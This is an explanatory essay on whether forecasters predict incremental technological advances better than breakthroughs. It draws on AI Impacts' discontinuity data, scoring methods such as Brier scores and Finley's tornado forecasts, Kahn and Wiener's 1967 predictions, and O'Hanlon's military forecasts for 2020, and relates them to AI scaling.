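# How Forecasters Misjudge Incremental and Breakthrough Advances, and What This Means for AI

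## What counts as an incremental or a breakthrough advance, and how forecasts are scored

Technology forecasting means predicting which machines, materials and techniques will appear, when, how well they will work and how fast they will spread. It became a discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* dates the start of the modern period to *Toward New Horizons*, a survey that a committee under Theodore von Karman wrote for the Army Air Forces in 1945. Many forecasts since then have relied on either expert judgment or trend extrapolation, which assumes that the past rate of change will continue. The best-known trend of this kind is Moore's law, the observation that computer processing power improves at a steady rate.

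People commonly suppose that experts forecast routine improvements well and breakthroughs badly, because a chip somewhat faster than last year's follows an existing trend, while a device that does something no earlier device could do may not follow any. Whether they are right matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because developers make much of their progress by enlarging systems they already know how to build, and some of the resulting abilities could be dangerous. Testing this belief is harder than it looks, because it requires definitions that do not depend on who was surprised and scores that do not reward a forecaster for ignoring rare events.

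### New methods and new results

Researchers who study innovation in companies first distinguished radical from incremental innovations by how much new knowledge they involved. In *The Adoption of Radical and Incremental Innovations*, Dewar and Dutton (1986) called a new production process radical if it contained a high degree of new knowledge and incremental if it contained a low degree. They then studied what led 40 footwear manufacturers to adopt each type. According to the Open University's *Disruptive innovation*, Tushman and Anderson proposed a different test that same year, based on whether an innovation enhances or destroys the competences of established companies.

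Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, argued that a single scale from incremental to radical leaves too much out. They distinguished a product's components from the way those components fit together. For a maker of large ceiling fans, a better blade or a stronger motor is an incremental innovation, while central air conditioning is a radical one because compressors and refrigerants bring in new technical disciplines. A small portable fan falls somewhere between, since it uses much the same parts in a new arrangement. Such modest changes can badly hurt a company that misreads them. In the mid-1970s, Xerox faced competitors with smaller, more reliable copiers that needed little new science. Although Xerox had invented the core technologies, it took almost eight years to bring out a competitive product and lost half its market share in that time.

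These definitions mostly concern what the maker has to learn, rather than what the user can now do. Henderson and Clark describe radical innovation as based on different scientific and engineering principles, and say only that it "often opens up whole new markets". Whether the method is new and whether the result is new are therefore separate questions, and combining the answers gives four cases.

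| | Result of a familiar kind | Result nobody could get before |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing method** | A ceiling fan with a better blade | An aeroplane that can cross the Atlantic without stopping, after years of small gains in range |
| **New method** | A telephone with digital dialling in place of analog | Central air conditioning, which cools the air that a fan could only move |

From here on, an *incremental advance* means an improvement on a measure already in use, made by refining or enlarging an existing method, as with the fan blade. A *breakthrough advance* makes possible something that could not be done before, as the aeroplane and the air conditioner did. It helps to state whether the method, the result or both were new in each case. Digital dialling, for example, is new only in method, and the caller may hardly notice. The categories have no sharp boundaries, and Henderson and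 Clark call their own distinctions matters of degree.

Forecasters themselves seem to care more about results. *Forecasting Technology Discontinuities in the ICT Industry* (2015) presented hypothetical cases to 29 experts in information and communication technology. The experts gave the most weight to the benefit that users perceived when predicting a break with the past.

The top right cell, an old method with a new result, matters most for AI. Developers improve AI systems largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, more data or a larger model with broadly the same method. A model's prediction error can fall smoothly with scale, following fitted formulas called scaling laws, while particular abilities seem to emerge over a narrow range of model sizes.

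The Atlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump in a record. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes the jump to a threshold, the range an aeroplane needed to cross the ocean. Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at up to 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of a liner in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But its range was far too short. Aeroplanes kept improving in speed and range without affecting the Atlantic record until 1919, when Alcock and Brown flew the roughly 1,600 miles in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

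Crossing times alone would have given no warning of the jump, but someone who plotted the range of aeroplanes against the width of the ocean might have come close to predicting the year. Grace makes this argument explicitly about the first intercontinental missile in 1957. An unpowered projectile has to reach a certain speed to travel that far, so someone following rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. This method only works if the forecaster knows where the threshold lies. The width of an ocean is known, but there may be no equivalent figure for how large an AI model must be to do a given job.

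Even when the thresholds are known, forecasters can misjudge an advance if nobody is tracking the right quantity. Falling prices are a very incremental trend, yet the National Academies blame early misjudgments of the personal computer, the mobile phone and the Internet on a failure to imagine the combined effect of falling prices and growing networks.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research project on how AI may develop, measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* divides the new gain by the past yearly rate and subtracts the years that actually passed. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

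AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures a jump by how many years of progress it represents on the past trend. It classes jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and those of 100 years or more as large. It also calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with a well-formed trend. That judgment matters because the size of a jump depends on the curve drawn through the past data. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was some 400 years early if ship size was growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early on the steeper curve that the Royal Navy's ships seem to fit. The same gain also counts as more years when the past trend is slow. The highest temperature at which any material could superconduct, meaning carry electricity without resistance, had been rising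 by 0.41 kelvin a year, so a gain of a little under 60 kelvin in 1987 counted as 140 years of progress.

The researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from acquaintances, questions on Facebook and Quora, and a public bounty. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that the bounty paid between $50 and $500 for a strong example. The researchers then investigated the suggestions for which they could find data. They describe the resulting set as heavily skewed toward large jumps, and they treat their rates as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

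Large jumps were rare. Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of them equal to at least a century. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the long-range Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and the 1987 superconductor. About a third of the trends contained such a jump, but the rate per data point was only 1.4%. Those few points accounted for an average of 14% of all the progress in a trend.

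Grace did not sort the ten by method, but judging by her descriptions, only nuclear weapons and the superconductor clearly rest on new basic science. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun were much bigger versions of familiar things, and telegraphs already worked on land. This is a rough sorting of a small, hand-picked set, but it gives little support to the idea that big jumps need new methods.

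The size of a jump is its distance from the trend on one chosen measure, not its importance, so a jump in this sense is not the same as a breakthrough. The *Great Eastern* was a jump, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. Penicillin produced no jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the neural network that turned image recognition toward its present methods in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short trend. The ratings of chess programs rose so evenly that a point only four years early stands out.

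Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, the growth rate before a jump is a poor guide to growth after it.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that prove correct. Its weakness has been public knowledge since 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. For 18 districts of the central and eastern United States he stated, usually twice a day, whether conditions favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs the totals:

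| | Tornado came | No tornado came |
|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 | 72 |
| **Finley forecast none** | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. That person would have missed all 51 tornadoes, while Finley warned of 28.

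The 72 warnings without a tornado are *false positives*, and the 23 tornadoes without a warning are *false negatives*. In technology, a false positive is an advance that someone forecast but that did not happen, and a false negative is an advance that happened without a forecast. One of Gilbert's remedies was to leave out the 2,680 easy cases and divide the 28 successes by the 123 occasions when a tornado was forecast, occurred, or both. By this measure, Finley scores 23%, and someone who always predicts no tornado scores zero.

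Gilbert's naysayer is an early case of a *no-change baseline*, a forecast that everything stays as it is. A method that cannot beat this baseline on ordinary questions adds little. When events are rare, the baseline is hard to beat on accuracy, but matching it is worth almost nothing. AI Impacts filled its set with likely jumps, yet a forecaster who denied at every new data point that a large, robust jump was coming would have been right 98.6% of the time while missing all ten jumps.

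Forecasts that give probabilities can be scored more finely. *Calibration* is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still not be useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

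Brier's own score rewards calibration and also rewards telling one day from another. The usual modern version for yes-or-no questions, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025) defines, takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the difference. The average over all questions is the *Brier score*. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Brier's original formula adds up both outcomes and runs from 0 to 2.)

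Take a forecaster who gives 90% to a routine event, that next year's best laptop battery will outlast this year's, and 2% to a rare one, that a laptop will go on sale that runs for a month on one charge. If the routine event happens, the forecast scores 0.01. If the rare one fails to happen, it scores 0.0004, and if it does happen, 0.96. A single surprise is expensive. Over many questions the expense nearly vanishes. Suppose there are 100 rare events in question and two of them occur:

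- A forecaster who says 0% every time gets 0.020.
- A skilled forecaster who picks out ten candidates, gives each 20%, gives the rest 0%, and has both real events among the ten, gets 0.016.

The second forecaster's remarkable performance improved the score by only 0.004. On 100 routine questions, half of which come true, a forecaster who can sort them into a well-calibrated 80% group and a 20% group scores 0.16, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. That gain is more than twenty times as large, so an average over both kinds of question mostly reflects skill on the routine ones. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to the Brier score in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, arguing that it gives too much weight to questions about events with a high base rate. Each raw score also has to be compared with the baseline for its own set of questions,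 so a score of 0.02 on breakthroughs and 0.16 on routine progress does not mean that anyone forecasts breakthroughs better.

The National Academies argue that a forecast succeeds if decisions based on it turn out better than decisions made without it. By that standard, accuracy matters less, and the list of ten candidates is very useful to someone who has to prepare, even with eight false positives. But researchers usually can't observe how the decisions would have gone without the forecast, so in practice they score accuracy.

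### Missing forecasts and hindsight

We can count Finley's 23 false negatives only because he made a forecast for every district and every period. (Even so, he complained that more than 800 reporting stations were too few to catch every tornado.) Lists of predicted technologies don't cover every possibility in this way. If a panel names 100 inventions that it expects within thirty years, a later reader can count the false positives by marking the ones that never came. The false negatives aren't on the list, because nobody on the panel thought of them. A panel can therefore get a respectable hit rate while missing the most important developments of its period. Counting what it missed requires a second list, of what actually happened, compiled by someone who was not working from the first.

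Making the second list after the fact also introduces bias. Paleka and colleagues examined forecasting questions that researchers had generated from old news reports. News reports are more likely to cover events that happened than events that quietly failed to happen, and some of the questions were so specific that nobody would have thought to ask them beforehand. On one set of these questions, even weak classifiers were more than 80% accurate because the questions gave away the answers.

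The labels "incremental" and "breakthrough" carry a similar risk, because when someone selects cases for their extreme outcomes, sound forecasts look timid and a person who always predicts upheaval looks wise. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster, who made the best use of the available information, with an "extremist" who added a large constant to each of the ideal forecaster's predictions. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. When the researchers scored the same forecasts on only the highest 5% of outcomes, the ideal forecaster's error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) also describes this bias and the incentive it gives forecasters to exaggerate.

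A historian who counts only the advances that astonished people as "breakthroughs" learns very little from finding that experts failed to predict them. AI Impacts' ten events have the same limitation. They are on the list because they departed from a trend, so trend extrapolation failed on them by definition, and they cannot serve as evidence that it fails on breakthroughs.

As a remedy, Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by the forecast and never by the outcome. For technology, this means using the wording of the question before anyone knew the answer. "How high will the record be in five years?" counts as a question about an incremental advance, whatever the record turns out to be, while "Will anyone do this for the first time?" counts as one about a breakthrough, even if the answer is no. This method still leaves out advances that nobody asked about. Few studies of past forecasts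 sorted their questions by how radical the advance was, so anyone comparing the two types usually has to sort the questions from published results, already knowing the outcomes.

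## The 1967 forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned long-range forecaster, and the sociologist Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book about how the world might change by then. Both worked at the Hudson Institute, a research centre Kahn had co-founded six years earlier. Time's review, *The Shape of Tomorrow*, described the institute's speciality as "educated guesswork" for clients such as the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission. Much of the book consists of scenarios, which Kahn and Wiener did not offer as likely futures. But a few pages list 135 possible innovations under three headings, and readers can now check those against what happened.

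Kahn and Wiener called 100 of the innovations "very likely" before the end of the century. They put another 25, starting with "true" artificial intelligence, under "less likely but important possibilities". They called the remaining ten "far-out" and did not believe any would happen by 2000, if ever.

Kahn and Wiener ranked the innovations by likelihood rather than by how radical they were, so their headings only roughly match the division between incremental advances and breakthroughs. The "very likely" list includes some innovations that would have been breakthroughs, such as human hibernation lasting months or years. Still, they published the ranking decades before 2000, so hindsight can't have shaped it.

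### Marking the "very likely" list

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported how the 100 "very likely" innovations had turned out. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, describes how eight judges from industry and universities, with experience across the sciences, independently rated every item. A rating of 1 ("Bingo") meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, and 2 ("Okay") meant a good one that had. The other ratings were 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard.

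That rule is fairly strict. If seven judges said "Okay" and the eighth said "Not Yet", the average came to 2.125 and the item failed. Muehlhauser adds that averaging these ratings is technically improper, because the step from "Okay" to "Not Yet" may not equal the step from "Oops" to "What?". He doubts that this changed the overall result much. The judges differed greatly on how many of the innovations had happened. They agreed most on plainly worded items, such as direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

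Other people have graded the book's forecasts and got broadly similar figures. The futurist Andy Hines, trying to grade harshly, found that 49% of the same 100 items had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked a different selection of 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, including some about population and the labour force. He counted a forecast with a single target date as correct only if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side, or about ten years early or late for a 33-year forecast. Twelve of the 32 forecasts (37.5%) passed. Some failed because the events came too soon, including two labour-force predictions for 2000 that had come true by 1968 and 1969.

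The overall figure hides a large difference between subjects. When Albright grouped the 100 items into nine fields, about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct. In each of the other eight fields, which included materials, aerospace, health and defence, the figure was about half or less. (Forecasts of military technology for 2020 show a similar gap between information technologies and physical ones.)

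Albright's explanation is that computing and communication had sustained trends already visible in 1967. Components were becoming more capable and cheaper. Greater capability made more complex applications possible, and lower costs let more people experiment and contribute improvements, which kept the trends going. Albright also asked whether drivers such as Moore's law had made this field more predictable than others.

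He offered this explanation after the results were in, and one successful field out of nine can't show that trends were the cause. Computing may also have attracted more money, or its forecasts may have been worded more loosely. "Pervasive business use of computers", for example, is easy to fulfill. But Kahn and Wiener had made a related argument in the book itself. Muehlhauser quotes them as saying that broad, long-term trends are far easier to project than sequences of unique events, although their examples were drawn from areas like city planning and international relations, not rival technologies.

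Comparing the best-rated and worst-rated forecasts gives a rough test of whether forecasts did worse when they depended on new methods. Albright's panel did not sort the forecasts this way, so the comparison is made in hindsight. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, business computing, satellite broadcasts to homes and multiple uses for lasers. Computers, communications satellites and lasers all existed by 1967, so these forecasts mostly required improving known devices or finding more uses for them, although satellite broadcasting to homes was a new result.

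Two of the four worst-rated items were human hibernation for hours or days and human hibernation for months or years. Each needed both a new method and a new result. The third was the use of nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power, although nuclear explosives had existed for more than twenty years. The fourth was inexpensive and reasonably effective missile defence. An existing method therefore did not guarantee success, but eight items from the ends of a list of 100 can't show much more than that.

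### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

Whether 45% is a bad result depends partly on how obvious the predictions looked in 1967 and how confident the two authors were. Muehlhauser points out that there is no baseline for comparison, because nobody polled other experts on the same list at the time. In the book, the two authors wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

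Muehlhauser takes this to mean the forecasters expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen. That would be extreme overconfidence. In studies he cites, untrained people who said they were 90% sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question were right 70% to 80% of the time.

The Brier score, where lower is better, penalizes such confidence when it is wrong. Suppose Kahn and Wiener gave every item a 90% probability. The 45 successes would score 0.01 each and the 55 failures 0.81 each, for an average of 0.45. Giving every item a probability of zero would also have scored 0.45, and giving every item 50% would have scored 0.25.

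Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, because he finds it hard to imagine anyone expecting 90% or more of such radical and specific predictions to come true. Perhaps the authors meant that 90 to 95 of the items had "a great likelihood" of happening, which might mean anything from 65% to 90%. Even then, 90 items at 65% each would imply nearly 60 successes, well above the 45 that Albright's panel found.

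Muehlhauser ends up favouring the harsher reading because Kahn and Wiener described the 25 "less likely" innovations as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". He takes this to mean odds between five to one against and five to one in favour, or probabilities between one in six (17%) and five in six (83%). If everything on the "less likely" list was less likely than everything on the "very likely" list, each of the 100 "very likely" innovations must have had a probability above 83%.

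This argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on a parenthetical remark. "Give or take a factor of five" could describe how rough the authors' odds were, rather than the range within which the different items fell. Kahn and Wiener also write that the book does not attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks this disclaimer applies to the scenarios and not to the lists, but admits that he may have misread the authors' intentions. Kahn and Wiener also cautioned that a forecaster's willingness to bet on something shows how confident they are, but often not how much they trust that confidence.

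### The "less likely" list

The second list is closer to a set of forecast breakthroughs, and Muehlhauser's reading of it allows a simple check. If each of the 25 innovations had the lowest implied probability, one in six, we would expect about 4 to succeed. With even chances, we would expect 12 or 13.

Albright's panel did not score these 25 items. One reader who scored them informally in 2008 found a single partial hit. "True" artificial intelligence had not arrived by 2000, and later progress doesn't change that result, because the deadline was part of the forecast.

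One person's informal scoring is weak evidence. No panel averaged out harsh or generous judgments, and Kahn and Wiener's items are worded loosely enough to allow both. Hines counted 25% of the "very likely" list as near misses, which suggests how much the count might change with a different scorer. A more generous reader might find two or three successes among the 25, but only a very generous one would find 12.

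The expected total of four holds whether or not the items are independent, but how surprising a low count is depends heavily on independence. If the 25 items were independent, so that the success of one did not change the chance of another, and each had a one-in-six chance, the probability of one success or none would be about 6%. If each had an even chance, it would be less than one in a million. But if all 25 had to succeed or fail together, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave each a one-in-six chance would see no successes five times out of six.

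The truth must lie between these extremes. Long hibernation, for example, could hardly be achieved without short hibernation, so those two failures on the "very likely" list are not really separate pieces of evidence. Innovations can also depend on the same branch of science or government budget. A single partial hit is therefore only mild evidence of overconfidence if Kahn and Wiener meant the bottom of their probability range, but much stronger evidence if they meant a probability near 50%.

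Taken at face value, about half as many of the "very likely" innovations happened as Kahn and Wiener expected. For the "less likely" ones, the number was at most a quarter of what even the lowest odds implied. This would fit the belief that forecasters do worse on more radical advances, but it depends on a disputed reading of the odds and one person's scoring of the forecasts. The lists also can't show which advances Kahn and Wiener failed to name, so all the errors counted are false positives.

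### Evidence that change is no harder to forecast

Other long-range forecasts give less support to the idea that bold predictions do worse. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. Technical expertise hardly improved accuracy, and people were worse at predicting a technology's effects than the technology itself.

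The result on change is surprising because forecasts of "no change" are usually correct. One possible reason is that people rarely predict the status quo unless someone has suggested that it is about to end, and in those cases the outcome may be hard to predict. Wise's categories also do not separate incremental advances from breakthroughs. A prediction that trains would get a little faster and a prediction that people would fly both count as predictions of change.

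In a more recent study for the US Department of Defense, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affect its accuracy. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* reports that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter horizons. They were as likely to predict an event too early as too late.

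According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the nine attributes included how mature and complex the technology was. These two come closest to measuring how radical an advance would be, and neither had a significant effect. That counts against a large difference between routine and radical advances but does not rule one out. The team had 310 forecasts with known outcomes, which is not many for separating nine influences, and an immature technology can still improve in small steps. The team also had to leave out forecasts too vague to check, which may have removed some of the most speculative.

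Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than others, as Albright had found for computing, but they could not explain why from their data. They also found that expert-based methods produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods best predicted the timing.

Mullins, who had worked on the earlier study, later repeated the exercise on 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, covering subjects such as population and energy as well as technology. The effect of the time horizon disappeared. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones, although the allowed error grew with the horizon, which made longer forecasts easier to pass. Numerical trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time and expert opinion 16%, compared with an estimated 21% for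 random guessing. The gap between expert opinion and guessing could be due to chance. Almost all the expert forecasts also came from one 1964 report by the think tank RAND, so the result could largely reflect the quality of that report.

The advantage of quantitative methods fits Albright's explanation, but it may also reflect a difference between incremental and breakthrough advances that the maturity and complexity attributes didn't show. Forecasters can extrapolate a trend only if someone has already been measuring it, which is normally true of incremental advances but often not of breakthroughs. Trend methods may therefore have done better partly because forecasters used them on easier questions. Separating the effect of the method from the difficulty of the questions would require forecasts of the same events made with trend methods and with other methods.

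## Forecasts of military technology for 2020

Unlike Kahn and Wiener, Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, said in advance how radical he expected each advance to be. In his 2000 book *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare*, he predicted whether each of 29 kinds of military technology would see moderate, high or revolutionary change by 2020. He graded the predictions himself in 2018.

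O'Hanlon wrote the book to dispute the idea, popular among American defence thinkers in the 1990s, that a "revolution in military affairs" would change warfare as much as carrier warfare, blitzkrieg and nuclear weapons had by 1945. As O'Hanlon recalls in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, proponents often cited Moore's law and argued that other fields, from rocketry to ground combat vehicles, were starting to advance at a similar pace.

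He checked this claim one field at a time. He began with what physics allows, read the research literature and consulted experts, including some at US weapons laboratories. He rejected a few of the bolder ideas early. Water blocks most radiation within about 100 metres, for instance, so he ruled out the new sensors that some people expected to make the oceans "transparent". He predicted revolutionary change for only two of the 29 technologies, computer hardware and computer software.

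### Three grades of change

O'Hanlon calls his grades subjective and somewhat imprecise, but he attaches rough meanings to them:

- *Moderate* change improves a technology's speed, range, lethality or other main characteristic by a few percent, or a couple of tens of percent at most.
- *High* change lets it do battlefield jobs far better than before, perhaps by 50% to 100%.
- *Revolutionary* change lets it do important battlefield jobs that nobody could even attempt at the start of the period.

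The first two grades describe incremental advances of different sizes. The third describes a breakthrough, because the result is new, whether or not the method is. The table compares the forecasts with the grades O'Hanlon gave in 2018.

| Forecast in 2000 | Moderate in 2018 | High in 2018 | Revolutionary in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderate (19 technologies)** | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| **High (8)** | 7 | 0 | 1 |
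| **Revolutionary (2)** | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both forecasts of revolutionary change (the bottom row) came true, while every forecast of high change was wrong, so the forecasts did not get steadily worse as the expected change got bigger. But two successes are very little evidence, especially since hardware and software depend so heavily on each other.

Both also continued a trend. A chip held roughly 10 million transistors in 2000 and more than a billion by 2015, about what Moore's law implied. Processors small and cheap enough to steer a mortar round, or to guide an interceptor into an incoming missile, were new, but they came from an existing method. O'Hanlon's success therefore suggests that people can foresee breakthroughs that come from continuing a trend, but it provides little evidence about whether they can foresee breakthroughs that need a new method.

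Seven of the eight technologies rated "high" turned out to deserve only "moderate": two kinds of sensor (for chemicals and for germs), communication by radio and by laser, and three kinds of weapon (biological, nonlethal and radio-frequency). Several had looked promising in the laboratory but made little difference in the field. In 2000, for example, it seemed detectors might soon identify a germ by comparing its DNA with a large database. By 2018, a prototype from the Department of Homeland Security still took up to 15 minutes to identify a fairly narrow range of germs at close range. A laboratory device could search for many more but needed 24 hours.

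Forecasts about ships, engines and armour were easier. Many of the platforms of 2020, including the F-35 fighter and the *Gerald Ford* aircraft carrier, were already in research or prototype form in 2000, because the US military often takes twenty years to acquire a major weapon. O'Hanlon himself says "predictions" is almost too grandiose a word for these forecasts.

### Predicting moderate change for everything

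O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus, mainly because he had been right that most military technology would change slowly. He did not compare his forecasts with a baseline, but his published grades are enough to construct one. A forecast of moderate change for all 29 technologies would have matched 24 of the 2018 grades (83%), while O'Hanlon's forecasts matched 19 (66%). Someone could have made that forecast without hindsight, since it takes O'Hanlon's own scepticism only a little further.

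The flat forecast has the same weakness as Gilbert's "no tornado" forecast. It misses all three revolutions, while O'Hanlon predicted two of them and raised no false alarms. By Gilbert's measure, which leaves out the easy cases, O'Hanlon scores 67% on revolutionary change and the flat forecast scores zero. O'Hanlon scores lower on predicting which technologies would see more than moderate change. He named ten, but only three of those were among the five that did change that much. That gives him three out of twelve, or 25%, which is close to Finley's 23% for tornadoes.

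We can also count how far off each forecast was. O'Hanlon was wrong by one grade ten times, for a total of ten. The flat forecast was wrong by one grade twice and by two grades three times, for a total of eight, so it is still more accurate. But if we square the errors, as the Brier score does, a two-grade miss counts four times as much as a one-grade miss, and O'Hanlon does better, with a total of 10 against 14. The ranking therefore depends on how much worse it is to overlook a revolution than to expect too much of a chemical sensor. The flat forecast is useless for deciding where to spend a research budget, because it gives every technology the same grade.

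All of these figures depend on O'Hanlon's grading of his own forecasts, which he did two years before the forecast period ended. Some of his grades are debatable. He left optical and infrared sensors at "moderate", although he reports that the newest infrared detectors have up to 100 times as many pixels as those of twenty years earlier and concedes that people could debate whether this was revolutionary. Raising that grade would give his forecast and the flat forecast one fewer match each.

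Robotics is harder to classify. O'Hanlon upgrades it to "revolutionary" in his table, yet in the same paper he describes drones and other robots as important in niche areas, where they have mostly not displaced older systems. His companion paper, *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, defines revolutionary change more strictly, as progress that makes old weapons and tactics obsolete while making new ones possible. If robotics deserved only "high", O'Hanlon's original forecast was right, and he would have 20 matches instead of 19 and would have predicted every revolutionary advance.

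The war in Ukraine has produced more evidence about drones, but analysts disagree about whether the changes it has brought are revolutionary. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), concluded that drones had transformed the battlefield in an evolutionary way, and noted that humans still piloted most of them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that several trends from the same war together amount to a revolution in military affairs.

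### Surprises from combining known technologies

O'Hanlon says his approach went wrong in two areas, robotics and cybersecurity, and he traces both to computers, whose progress he had predicted correctly.

In robotics, computers and other components became small enough to put into many kinds of vehicle, and together they achieved more than O'Hanlon had expected from studying each technology separately. The wars that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001 also gave the US military strong reasons to use drones, which were more expendable and less politically visible than the alternatives for hunting al-Qaida. O'Hanlon could not have predicted that demand in 2000 from engineering knowledge alone. By 2018, he reports, the Department of Defense had some 20,000 unmanned vehicles.

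Forecasting technologies one at a time makes it hard to account for combinations. O'Hanlon's 29 technologies can form 406 pairs and 3,654 groups of three, too many for a forecaster to study in search of the few that would be useful. O'Hanlon accepted that a few fast-moving fields might, in theory, link existing weapons in revolutionary ways, but he doubted that faster computers with a new version of Windows could do much of this by themselves.

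The table does not show the cybersecurity miss because cyberattack was not one of the 29 categories, so anyone grading only those forecasts would overlook it. O'Hanlon expected much better computers but did not adequately anticipate the weaknesses that would come with them. Armed forces put computers into almost everything, with little thought for how an enemy might break in. In 2017 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found virtually no major US weapon whose computer systems anyone could confidently vouch for. O'Hanlon thinks this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the period.

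His forecast for 2020 to 2040 keeps the original categories and adds ten, including offensive cyber operations, artificial intelligence and the networking of many systems into one. The new categories cover the gap he found and at least one kind of combination. He still expects that the hardest thing to predict will be how large military organizations use the technologies they have.

Other technologies also grew from modest beginnings to uses that few people expected. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) gives the example of GPS. In 1977 government auditors criticized the programme because its future users had not formally established a need for it. Portable receivers still weighed eight kilograms at the start of the 1991 Gulf War. Today nearly every mobile US military platform relies on GPS, and the armed forces worry about depending on it too much.

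Lin argues that early forecasts concentrate on direct uses. Some of these disappoint because the supporting technology is not ready, while indirect uses take longer to appear and are harder to foresee. This would make the same forecasters too optimistic in the short run and too pessimistic in the long run. Lin supports the argument with selected cases, so we cannot use it to estimate how often either error happens.

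### Eighty-one predictions from the 1990s

Other writers of the period also chose 2020 as their target year. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected predictions from five sources: O'Hanlon's book, a magazine article, a think-tank report, a US Army study and a 1991 adventure novel by Ralph Peters, an army intelligence officer. It excluded predictions that were too vague to check, as well as those about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or purely naval or air operations. It also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available".

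This left 81 statements. Ten senior scientists and engineers, all civilian employees of the US Army, judged the statements in their own fields, and each statement had at least four assessors. When assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti went with the prevailing view instead of an average, giving extra weight to the assessors who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

Kott and Perconti judged each statement by whether the technology existed, regardless of its effect on warfare. The US Department of Defense rates a technology's maturity on a scale of readiness levels that ends at 9, for systems that have worked in real missions. Kott and Perconti required level 8, meaning that someone has built the actual system and shown in tests that it works. They did not require level 9 because whether a weapon is used in combat depends on politics as well as engineering. A statement also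 passed if the technology was on sale or in use anywhere in the developed world, even experimentally.

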